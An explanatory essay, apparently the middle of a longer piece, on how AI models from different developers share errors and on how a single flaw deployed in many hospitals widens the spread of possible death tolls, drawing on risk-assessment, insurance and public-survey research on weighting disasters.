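The 48 programs were not fully independent, since the same model often wrote versions in several languages. But among the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The comparison of 429 with 115 also leaves out how many programs failed each time, because an input counted once whether two programs failed on it or fifteen.

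Majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419.

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes on questions outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The vote did worse even though, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Difficulty alone can explain why several models get a question wrong, but not why they choose the same wrong answer, unless one wrong option is especially plausible.

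*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though those people answered different questions.

### Do errors grow more alike as models improve?

Two large studies from 2025 found that AI models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes. One of them, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of other developers' models in the same band. Its similarity measure adjusts for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions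 produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty explained little of the trend.

Kim and colleagues found the same trend after accounting for whether two models came from the same company. In their set of 71 models, a pair agreed on wrong answers about 5.5 percentage points more often when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

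More recent results mostly support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the cross-company figure. Leading models shared fewer errors with weaker, openly available models than with each other.

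However, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways when writing code, although several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, most models strayed from the tasks in strongly correlated ways, but the correlation between the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12. The trend in the 2025 studies may therefore depend on the task and the models compared.

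Joint failures can become rarer even if models' errors become more alike. If two models each err on 20% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 8.8% of cases. If their successors each err on only 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 2.6%. Patients are safer, but the second model repeats 53% of the first one's mistakes, up from 44%. A larger share of the remaining harm would come from errors that both models make.

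### When every model fails at once

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two have a correlation of zero. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. But the error rates and correlations are the same if the number of wrong models is always odd, with each possible combination equally likely, and then all three are wrong on one question in four. They are also the same if the number is always even, again with equally likely combinations, and then all three are never wrong together.

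*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all be wrong on only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain, and the paper's 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

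A mistake in the answer key would also make every model seem to fail at once. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the reference answers to its estimation questions as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts the overlap in models' errors into an equivalent number of independent models. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

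### People failed by every system they meet

*When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (Stanford HAI, 2023) describes a Stanford study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, with 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system improved, the benefit went mainly to people whom the other systems already classified correctly. The lead author, Connor Toups, said the team couldn't measure the effect on people's lives because it didn't know where companies had deployed the systems or who was using them.

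In 2026, the hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues partly filled this gap. It covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. The pymetrics models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. The researchers counted these as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each rejection had happened independently at the average rate, the figure would be about 3%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions. The study's baseline accounted for these differences, and people were still rejected for every position they applied for more often than it predicted, regardless of how many positions that was.

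They ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what would be expected if the employers had decided independently. The companies probably used a mixture of people and different software, which suggests that a shared vendor produced the extra correlation. But the comparison is inexact, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether employers called applicants back.

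Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for up to 330 days. One bad session could therefore affect every application in that period, even if each employer had a different model. In common-cause failure analysis, the stored results were a coupling factor in addition to the models.

The study can't show that the rejections were mistakes, because it has no separate measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also questions the broader worry that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of systemic exclusion. When Bommasani and colleagues had 495 models score 939 applicants, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. But applicants would have to apply for 25 related positions to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

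Repeated rejection also differs from the hospital case because the same flaw may harm one job applicant many times, while it harms each of the 1,000 patients once. A study that follows individuals would detect the applicant's repeated rejections but could miss the connection between the patients.

### From shared errors to shared harm

Models in a benchmark all answer the same questions, but real deployments receive different inputs, and a wrong output causes harm only if safeguards fail and someone acts on it. Two hospitals could use identical models but have different numbers of patients on heart drugs, or their doctors could differ in how often they overrule the model's score.

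The observation window matters too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hospital model has the slow-pulse flaw. If it does, each hospital has one death from it per year on average, at random times. If it doesn't, there are no such deaths. All copies give the same patient the same score, so their error correlation is 1. The correlation between two hospitals in whether they have a death from the flaw is very different:

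| Observation window | Chance of at least one death at a hospital, if the flaw exists | Correlation between two hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.27% | 0.0025 |
| One month | 8% | 0.07 |
| One year | 63% | 0.61 |

On any one day, few hospitals see a patient whom the flaw will kill, so a death in one hospital hardly changes the chance of a death in another that day. Over a year, most hospitals have such a death if the flaw exists and none do if it doesn't, so their results are strongly correlated. The correlation comes from uncertainty about whether the flaw exists. If analysts knew that it did, the correlation would be zero over any period, because each hospital's deaths would depend only on its own patients and staff.

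To measure how strongly real harms are correlated, researchers would need not only a record of model versions and dates but also each hospital's settings, the number of patients who could have triggered the flaw, the scores those patients received, what staff did next and what happened to the patients. If researchers didn't know how many patients were at risk, they might think a hospital was safe because it had no deaths, when it had treated nobody on the heart drug.

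Researchers would need the same records from hospitals with unrelated models or none, because a severe flu season can raise deaths everywhere, whatever software hospitals use. They could compare pairs of hospitals that share a model with pairs that don't, over the same months and with similar patients. If harms coincided more often in the pairs with a shared model, that would be evidence of the model's effect.

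Ghanem proposes a ratio that could serve as a starting point, although he designed it for AI systems that write and check software. It divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. For example, if two hospitals each have a harmful error in 2% of weeks, independent errors would coincide in 0.04% of weeks. If they actually coincide in 0.2% of weeks, the ratio is 5. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever a model changes, since an update can add or remove a shared flaw.

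Researchers could also run several vendors' models on the same stored patient records, much as Bommasani and colleagues did with job applicants. This would show which models misread the same patients, but not whether a doctor would have noticed in time. The test would require access that companies rarely give. pymetrics provided its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same. They recommend that legislators consider making such access compulsory for hiring algorithms.

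## How does a shared flaw change the spread of possible death tolls?

A shared flaw makes a death toll harder to predict only if there is uncertainty about something that affects many people at once, such as whether the flaw exists. If the flaw is known to exist and each patient triggers it independently, the toll varies no more from year to year than if every death had its own cause.

### Equal averages, different spreads

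Rheinberger and Treich use "catastrophic" to describe risks, not events. They call one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first risk's possible death tolls are more spread out.

They illustrate this with the US president and vice-president, who don't travel together. Suppose every flight has a 1% chance of a fatal crash. If the two share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they take separate planes, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way, and sharing a plane makes it slightly more likely that both survive. But sharing is the more catastrophic choice in this sense, because any fatal crash would kill both.

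Formally, a risk with toll D is more catastrophic than one with toll D′ if E[D] = E[D′] and

E[f(D)] ≤ E[f(D′)] for every concave function f

This covers every way of valuing outcomes in which each further death is at least as bad as the one before. That includes the weights used earlier, which raise the toll to the power a, whenever a is at least 1. For any such a, a more catastrophic risk therefore never scores lower than a less catastrophic one, provided the whole toll counts as one event.

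The condition has to hold for every such function, so it leaves some pairs of risks unranked. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) gives an example with three people. One risk has a 60% chance of one death and a 40% chance of three. The other has a 20% chance of none, a 60% chance of two and a 20% chance of three. Both have a mean of 1.8 deaths and the same variance. The first risk is more likely to kill all three people but less likely to kill at least two, so neither is more catastrophic than the other. A larger variance is necessary but not sufficient for one risk to be more catastrophic than another.

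The definition leaves open whether the deaths share a cause, a time or a place. *Evaluating Technological Risk* (Lathrop, 1981) lists five ways deaths can be bunched: by place, time, cause, identifiable group, and "state of nature", meaning one of the ways the world could turn out. A reactor accident bunches deaths in all five ways. A coal plant kills people fairly predictably, at scattered places and times, through lung diseases that doctors can't tell apart from those with other causes. Lathrop points out that a utility function over the number of deaths reflects only bunching by state of nature.

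### How correlation widens the spread

Suppose each of the 1,000 hospitals has 1,000 patients whose care depends on the model, and each patient has a one-in-1,000 chance (p = 0.001) of dying from a wrong score during the year. With n = 1,000,000 patients in total, the expected number of deaths is np = 1,000.

Write 1 for each patient who dies and 0 for each who survives. Each patient's record then has a variance of p(1 − p). If any two records have a correlation of r, each pair of patients adds 2rp(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The variance of the death toll is therefore

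Var(D) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)rp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

If r is zero, the standard deviation is the square root of 999, or about 32 deaths. If r is 0.01, the expected toll is still 1,000, but the term in square brackets is about 10,001, so the standard deviation rises a hundredfold to about 3,160.

Even a correlation of 0.01 matters here, because it means that if one patient dies, the chance that any other given patient dies rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and a million patients form about 500 billion pairs. This r compares what happens to two different patients, whereas the error correlations measured earlier compared two models' answers to the same question. It can therefore be zero even when all the hospitals run identical copies of a model.

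Correlations this small are easy to miss in data. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke (2009) compared flood insurance claims in 500 random pairs of US counties and found an average correlation of 0.04. In 91% of the pairs, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero. But when they compared the total claims of 100 random counties with those of another 100, the average correlation was 0.23, and for groups of 500 counties it was 0.71.

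They also calculated how much money an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss, would need to cover its claims in 99.5% of years. Expected claims are $1 million whether or not the losses are correlated. If the losses are independent, the insurer needs about $1.26 million, or $126 per policy. With a correlation of 0.1 between policies, it needs about $9.1 million, or $911 per policy. The larger figure is rough because the calculation uses a bell curve for total claims even though the losses are strongly correlated.

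When deaths are correlated, adding more patients doesn't make the spread small relative to the expected toll. If deaths are independent, the standard deviation falls from about 3% of the expected toll for a million patients to 0.3% for 100 million. With r = 0.01, it is about three times the expected toll in both cases. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) predicts a similar effect in financial markets, where the shared errors of trading agents built on language models persist as the number of agents grows.

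Nobody has the records needed to estimate r for AI disasters. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) recommends borrowing estimates from cloud outages, faults in widely used software, and model updates that made a product worse. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the risk of one AI failure causing losses for many policyholders at once is currently low, or insurers can manage it by excluding some losses from cover. The paper predicts that this will change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers.

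### Three risks that average 1,000 deaths a year

The same million patients can face very different risks with the same average toll.

In **Case A**, everyone knows that the model has the slow-pulse flaw and how deadly it is. Each patient has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of dying from it. The toll is close to 1,000 every year, with a standard deviation of about 32.

In **Case B**, all the hospitals run one model, which has a 1% chance of having a much deadlier flaw that would kill one patient in ten. The toll has a 99% chance of being zero and is otherwise about 100,000. The standard deviation is about 9,950, and neither possible toll is close to the average of about 1,000.

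In **Case C**, each hospital runs its own model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that would kill one in ten of that hospital's patients, or about 100 people. On average, ten hospitals have such a flaw. The standard deviation of the death toll is about 316. Models from separate developers share too many errors to be this independent, so real hospitals with different models would probably fall between Cases B and C.

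The expected squared toll is the variance plus the square of the mean. Since the mean is 1,000, every case starts from a million:

| Case | Standard deviation | Expected squared toll | Expected score at a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: known flaw, separate triggers | 32 | 1.0 million | about 3,980 |
| B: one possible flaw everywhere | 9,950 | 100 million | about 10,000 |
| C: 1,000 separate possible flaws | 316 | 1.1 million | about 4,030 |

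Both scores treat the year's toll as one event. Case B scores 100 times as high as case A when the toll is squared, but only about 2.5 times as high when it is raised to the exponent once proposed for US reactors. Case C scores barely higher than case A either way. Its standard deviation of 316 is ten times as large as case A's, but still small compared with the average toll of 1,000.

This ranking doesn't depend on using the variance. Cousin and Laurent (2008), in *Comparison results for exchangeable credit risk portfolios*, rank groups of interchangeable loans by how spread out their common probability of default is. By the same reasoning, B is more catastrophic than A, because a patient's chance of dying is fixed at 0.1% in A but is either zero or 10% in B. C is more catastrophic than A for the same reason within each hospital, and adding up independent hospitals preserves the order. *Robust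 Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) finds that total losses are more spread out when loans depend more strongly on a common factor. This supports ranking B above C, because all the hospitals in B share one flaw.

Even case B is far from the widest possible spread. Bernard and colleagues show that, for given individual risks, the spread is widest when people die together as often as possible. For these patients, that would mean a one-in-1,000 chance that all million die, with a standard deviation of about 31,600 deaths. In the least catastrophic arrangement, exactly 1,000 people would die every year.

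Some common measures of risk rank the more dangerous option as safer. Frey and McNeil (2002), in *VaR and Expected Shortfall in Portfolios of Dependent Credit Risks*, compare putting a whole fund into one bond with dividing it among 50 bonds, each with an independent 2% chance of default. Banks often judge such choices by value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a small, fixed chance of exceeding. At the 95% level, the single bond looks safer because its 2% chance of default is below the 5% cutoff. A health regulator who asked what toll to expect in the worst year out of 20 would make the same mistake, because the answer is at least about 1,500 deaths for case C and none for case B.

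A criterion based on the standard deviation would avoid this. Rheinberger and Treich describe one that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected deaths and rejects the risk if the total exceeds a limit. With a multiple of three, the total is about 1,095 for case A, 1,950 for case C and 30,850 for case B.

### What has to be uncertain

The deaths have a common cause in both cases. But r is zero in case A, for the same reason that the correlation between two hospitals disappeared earlier once analysts knew that the flaw existed. In case B, one death from the flaw proves that the flaw exists and raises every other patient's chance of dying from 0.1% to 10%, so r is about 0.1.

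The variance can be split to show where the difference comes from. Let S stand for the facts that many patients share, such as whether their hospital's model has the flaw:

Var(D) = E[Var(D | S)] + Var(E[D | S])

The first term is the chance variation that remains when S is known, because nobody can predict which patients will meet the trigger. The second comes from uncertainty about S. The terms are 999 and zero in case A, and 900 and 99 million in case B, so chance among individual patients contributes less than 0.001% of the variance in case B. Frey and McNeil reach the same conclusion about large loan portfolios, where the probability of extreme losses depends almost entirely on uncertainty about the common economic conditions.

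So a shared cause is not enough to make a risk catastrophic in this sense. A known flaw can still produce a wide spread if its trigger might occur everywhere. Suppose the hospitals know about the slow-pulse flaw and don't use the model for patients on the relevant heart drugs. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance that a drug shortage forces doctors across the country to prescribe a substitute that also slows the pulse, without anyone realising that the model misreads those patients too. If that would cause 100,000 deaths, the range of possible tolls is the same as in case B, although nobody doubts that the flaw exists.

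Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system that could make driving safer for less skilled drivers and so even out the risk between people. But a software bug might make the system fail in every car on the same day. Each driver's risk could fall while the risk of a very large accident rose.

The drug shortage might kill patients over many months and in hundreds of towns. The range of possible death tolls is still wide, because one uncertain event determines the risk for all of them. In Lathrop's terms, their deaths are bunched by state of nature but scattered in time and place.

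Case A is also simpler than most real flaws because it assumes the death rate is known. Suppose developers are sure the flaw exists but think it is equally likely to kill 500 or 1,500 people a year, depending on how often doctors overrule the model. The average is still 1,000, but the standard deviation rises to about 501, more than in case C. Confirming that a flaw exists reduces the spread much less if nobody has measured how much harm it does.

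### The observation window

All these figures are for one year. Frey and McNeil also fix a period in advance, typically a year. This makes little difference for a loan, because a default happens at a particular time. But a flawed model can keep killing people for as long as hospitals use it, so the length and starting date of the period affect how large its toll appears.

Suppose the original hospital flaw causes 1,000 deaths between July and the following June. Calendar-year totals split these deaths into two entries of about 500, which together score about 3,470 at a = 1.2, compared with 3,980 for a single entry. Shorter windows split the toll further. If the flaw in case B exists, it kills about 274 patients a day. Scoring each day separately and adding the results would lower the year's expected score from about 10,000 to 3,070.

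Short windows can also lead to a statistical error. The daily toll in case B has a standard deviation of about 27. An analyst who treated the 365 days as independent would calculate a standard deviation of about 520 for the year, but the true figure is 9,950. The days are correlated because a flaw in the model on Monday is still there on Tuesday unless someone removes it.

Lathrop's example of nuclear waste is harder still. If the casings around the waste failed, people might die over many generations. A year-by-year risk assessment would never show a large toll, even though a single failure had caused all the deaths.

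Long windows have the opposite effect and merge unrelated harms. In case C, a yearly total combines the deaths from about ten separate flaws. The table gives the expected squared score for a year under each counting rule, assuming that no two patients die in the same incident:

| Case | Each death separate | One event per flaw | One total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
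| B | 1,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 million | 1.1 million |

Case C, in which every hospital has a different model, looks slightly worse than case A if the analyst squares the yearly total, but ten times better if the analyst treats each flaw as its own event. If the analyst treats every death as separate, all three cases look the same.

Companies that model natural disasters for insurers handle this by reporting two curves. Verisk, one such company, describes an aggregate curve, which covers losses from all of a year's events, and an occurrence curve, which covers only the largest. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) relates both curves to the number of events and the size of each. If each flaw counts as one event, the aggregate curve for case C would centre on 1,000 deaths and the occurrence curve on about 100. For case B the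 two curves would be identical. Reporting both would show whether a large yearly total came from one flaw or several, but the occurrence curve still depends on what counts as an event.

### Before and after the flaw comes to light

A risk can also become less catastrophic, in this technical sense, when the news gets worse. In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance that the hospital model has the slow-pulse flaw, which would kill about 1,000 people a year. Before anyone checks, the expected toll is 100 and the standard deviation is about 300. If the deaths were independent and had the same expected toll, the standard deviation would be only 10.

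Now suppose the developer confirms the flaw but can't fix it for a year. The expected toll rises tenfold to 1,000, and the standard deviation falls to about 32. The patients are in much greater danger, but the risk has turned into case A. Rheinberger and Treich's definition doesn't imply that this is an improvement, because it compares only risks with the same expected number of deaths. But an assessor who gave extra weight to spread alone would be most concerned about the flaw before the developer confirmed it.

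By the end of the year, only one of the possible tolls has occurred. If it is 1,000 deaths, you can't tell from that number alone what kind of risk the patients faced. It could be the result of an ordinary year in case A or case C, or of the bad outcome of the 10% chance. To tell which, an investigator would have to find out how many flaws were involved and what people had known beforehand.

A year without deaths is just as ambiguous. If a trigger like the drug shortage has an independent 1% chance of occurring each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a death. Over the same ten years, the known flaw in case A would kill about 10,000 people. A regulator who compared the two safety records would most likely conclude that the model with the rare trigger was safe, although both models had the same expected toll.

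## Do scattered deaths deserve the extra weight given to disasters?

Most reasons for giving large disasters extra weight don't apply to scattered deaths. Some require the deaths to happen in one place at one time. Others apply only once people learn that the deaths have a common cause, and then the harm depends more on how people react than on how many died.

### Emergency services and communities

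A large accident can injure more people than nearby hospitals can treat. Suppose a train crash seriously injures 300 people near a town whose hospitals have room for 100 of them. If a quarter of the other 200 die for lack of care, that is 50 people who would have survived if the same injuries had been spread across 300 towns. The death toll already includes those 50 people, so an assessor who also raises the toll to a power above 1 counts the overload twice.

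In the hospital case, the flaw kills fewer than three patients a day across the whole country, so it doesn't overload any hospital. An AI flaw could overload hospitals if it were triggered in many deployments at once, for example if a faulty update shut down patient monitoring everywhere overnight. Overload depends on how many people need the same help at the same time, whether or not the same flaw harmed them.

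Disasters can also destroy communities. If 200 people die in a village of 600, the survivors may lose their school, their shops and a third of their neighbours. The hospital flaw kills one patient in each of 1,000 places, so it does no such damage.

For families, scattered deaths may be worse. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available planes has an unknown defect that is certain to make it crash. Travelling separately guarantees one death and three grieving relatives. Travelling together gives a 75% chance that everyone lives and a 25% chance that nobody is left to grieve. The expected number of deaths is one either way. The hospital deaths are like the separate flights because they leave about 1,000 families in mourning.

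Scattered victims may still belong to one social group. Lathrop suggests that people may see harm to 100 citizens from a technology that benefits everyone as a necessary evil, but worry more if all 100 are poor or work with asbestos. The victims of the hospital flaw are all heart patients, which may be a reason for extra concern, but that reason would be just as strong if the flaw had killed ten of them.

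### Tolls that threaten a whole society

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for extra weight with an example that Rheinberger and Treich also discuss. He imagines three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths:

| Problem | Expected score at a = 1.2 |
|---|---|
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | about 9,150 |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | about 660 |
| 200 deaths for certain | about 580 |

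Sunstein would tackle the threat to 200 million people first. He argues that losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. He also worries that governments would give this threat the lowest priority, because people often neglect very unlikely disasters.

His argument is about how much of society would be left, so it doesn't require the deaths to happen together. If a flaw in a widely used medicine killed 200 million Americans one at a time over five years, the country would still lose most of its workers, parents and officials. Spreading the deaths out would give the survivors more time to adapt, but probably not enough to make the loss ordinary.

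The hospital flaw is far below this scale. About three million people die in the US each year, so another 1,000 deaths would not threaten the country's ability to function. Sunstein's argument supports a weight that stays close to 1 for most accidents and rises steeply for enormous ones, whereas a fixed exponent of 1.2 adds extra weight from the second death onward.

### Trust, politics and the wider economy

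After a major accident, customers may avoid an industry and governments may restrict it. Scattered deaths can have these effects only if someone connects them. Lathrop calls this attributability. He points out that poor engineering in general might kill far more motorists than one badly designed fuel tank, but the fuel tank might cause a stronger public reaction because it is easier to identify.

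In the hospital case, no such reaction would occur while death certificates listed only infections. If an investigator traced 1,000 deaths to one model, the reaction could come all at once. The political and economic damage would then resemble that from a single disaster, even though the deaths had been spread over a year.

A possible death toll can have political effects before anyone dies. Lathrop describes a liquefied natural gas terminal planned for Oxnard, California. Consultants judged the site very safe, but their analysis mentioned that the worst credible accident could kill up to 70,000 people. After a political debate about that figure, the terminal had to go somewhere remote. An analysis of an AI model used in hospitals would contain a comparable figure only if someone added up the possible deaths at every hospital using the model.

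When nurses lose trust in a model that misreads infected patients and stop relying on it, their patients benefit. Distrust does harm when hospitals also switch off other models that work well. An assessor could estimate how many patients would die as a result and add those deaths to the toll. That number would depend on how widely the distrust spread, which could differ greatly between two flaws that had each killed 1,000 people.

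### What one death reveals about the next

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reject formulas based only on the death toll, partly because an accident is also a signal of future trouble. A small accident can have large effects if it convinces people that worse ones are likely. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and strengthened public opposition to nuclear power.

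Scattered deaths from a shared flaw can be very strong evidence that more deaths will follow. In the earlier example, the flaw had a 10% chance of existing. Proof that it had killed one patient would raise the next year's expected deaths from 100 to 1,000 if nobody could fix it, because every other hospital has the same model.

Later deaths barely change that forecast, but an exponent of 1.2 gives them more weight. The first death adds 1 to the score, while the thousandth adds about 4.8. If the score is meant to reflect what we learn about future risk from each death, the extra weight should go to the earlier deaths.

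This argument does give a reason to treat a shared flaw differently from unrelated accidents. If 1,000 patients die from 1,000 unrelated mistakes, one death is weak evidence about the danger at other hospitals. But a shared flaw is a useful signal only if somebody finds it.

The signal also provides information without adding harm. An assessor who already includes next year's expected deaths in the forecast would count them twice by giving extra weight to the death that revealed them. Early discovery can even save lives, because it gives the developer a chance to stop the harm partway.

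### Do people want disasters to count for more?

Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from surveys and experiments on risks to life. Thirteen are evidence against disaster aversion, three support it and three are mixed. In 1984, for example, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that each killed one person or accidents that killed 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large ones would have lowered the expected number of deaths by 10%.

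Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the London Underground, where a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) studied how passengers valued safety there and asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents.

Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, give the full results. Only 20% agreed that the single accident was worse, 13% were neutral and 67% disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich describe the 67% as people who thought separate accidents were worse, but some of them may have thought the two were equally bad. The next question allowed for this. Respondents had to choose between two safety schemes that would each save 25 to 30 lives over 25 years:

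| Preferred scheme | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Prevent deaths in large accidents | 23% |
| Both equally good | 31% |
| Prevent deaths in small accidents | 46% |

One reason, which emerged in discussions with respondents, was that many doubted that spending money would prevent large accidents, because they thought the causes were unique and unpredictable. Their doubt was about whether the safety scheme would work, so it doesn't show that they thought deaths in large accidents mattered less. It also applies poorly to a known flaw in an AI model, because a developer may be able to correct the flaw everywhere at once.

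The researchers also asked how many deaths in small accidents would be as important to prevent as a given number in large ones. On average, respondents valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. A later calculation using a different method gave 0.79.

The later method gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, then compares the average scores. Jones-Lee and Spackman defend it with an example. If half of a group values A twice as much as B, and the other half values B twice as much as A, the group should be neutral. But averaging the ratios gives 1.25 in favour of whichever option is the numerator. The later method gives a ratio of 1, which is neutral.

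According to *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents*, the engineer Philip Thomas argues that the rail industry used a statistic biased towards low values. He calls it the Valuation Index, and it appears to be the same as the newer method. If nine people value preventing large and small accidents equally and a tenth person values preventing large ones 100 times as much, the simple average is 10.9, but the newer method gives 1.11. The newer method limits the effect of one careless answer, but it also limits the effect of a sincere strong opinion. Whichever average is used, twice as many Underground respondents preferred the scheme for small accidents as preferred the one for large accidents.

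These findings changed policy. In 1994, British Rail began using a value of £2 million per life for accidents that threatened many people who had little control, or where the risk was already high. This was 2.8 times the value it used for accidents such as single deaths on platforms. In 2003, the rail industry's safety body stopped using different values for large and small accidents.

A major crash did little to change public opinion. In 1998, 20% of respondents in another study wanted to put rail safety ahead of road safety because rail accidents could be large. The next year, 31 people died in a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. Researchers then repeated the study with a new sample that included more regular rail users, and the share rose only to 23%.

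Two larger surveys in 2006, with 1,033 and 1,957 people, found a small preference in the other direction. Respondents valued preventing a death in a large collision 1.18 times as much as preventing a single death, and a death in a large tunnel fire 1.11 times as much. If the collision killed ten people, a ratio of 1.18 would mean an exponent of about 1.07. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) report in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* that the extra value for accidents with several deaths was not statistically significant.

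### Evidence on the other side

One of the three results that support disaster aversion comes from Hubert and colleagues, who questioned 22 senior French officials in 1991. They asked what probability of an accident killing 100 or 1,000 people would be as bad as a 10% chance of an accident killing ten. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would answer 1% and 0.1%. The officials' answers implied strong disaster aversion. However, the officials were responsible for local safety, and Rheinberger and Treich suggest that they may have considered constraints that other people would ignore.

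Swedish public administrators were more divided. Carlsson and colleagues found in 2012 that about 40% preferred to prevent large traffic accidents, about 40% small ones, and the rest had no preference. Members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents that each kill one person.

Itaoka and colleagues found disaster aversion in a 2006 survey about nuclear and fossil-fuel power. Respondents paid more attention to how many people a nuclear accident could kill than to how likely it was. By contrast, Rheinberger (2010) estimated an exponent of 0.84 in the road safety experiment described earlier. Nuclear accidents are rare and frightening, and people can do little to avoid them, whereas drivers feel they have some control. The results may therefore differ because of the type of hazard, not the number of deaths.

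Wording also affects which risks people accept. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an outbreak threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. When they described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

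Low exponents may also reflect a limit of human feeling rather than a considered judgement. Rheinberger and Treich discuss psychophysical numbing, the tendency to react less to each additional death as the total grows. If 1,000 deaths feel less than ten times as bad as 100, survey responses will produce an exponent below 1, but that doesn't mean a regulator should value each additional life less.

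For AI, the most important gap is that these studies don't seem to have asked people to compare one large accident with small accidents they knew shared a cause. The outbreak experiment comes close, because one disease causes all the deaths. But the disease is the same under both programmes, so the answers can't show whether a common cause matters.

A better survey would compare 30 deaths in one train crash with 30 deaths in separate crashes. It would tell some respondents that the separate crashes had unrelated causes, and others that the same faulty brake caused them all. In Rheinberger's road safety study, respondents said that the person in charge should be accountable for repeated small accidents, but treated rare large ones as bad luck. That suggests people might judge the crashes caused by the faulty brake more harshly than the single crash, since the operator had 29 chances to fix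 the brake.

### One gamble for everyone

People may object to a shared flaw because someone else has exposed them all to the same gamble. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, distinguishes this objection from a dislike of high death tolls. She compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people, each with one expected death:

| How the risk arises | Expected squared toll |
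|---|---|
| Each person has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of dying | about 2 |
| There is a 10% chance that a chemical is harmful, in which case each person has a 1-in-100 chance of dying | about 11 |
| There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies | 1,000 |

The uncertain chemical resembles a possible flaw in a hospital model. If the chemical is harmful, about ten people will die, probably at different times and places. Each person's health affects whether they die, but the same fact about the chemical puts them all in danger.

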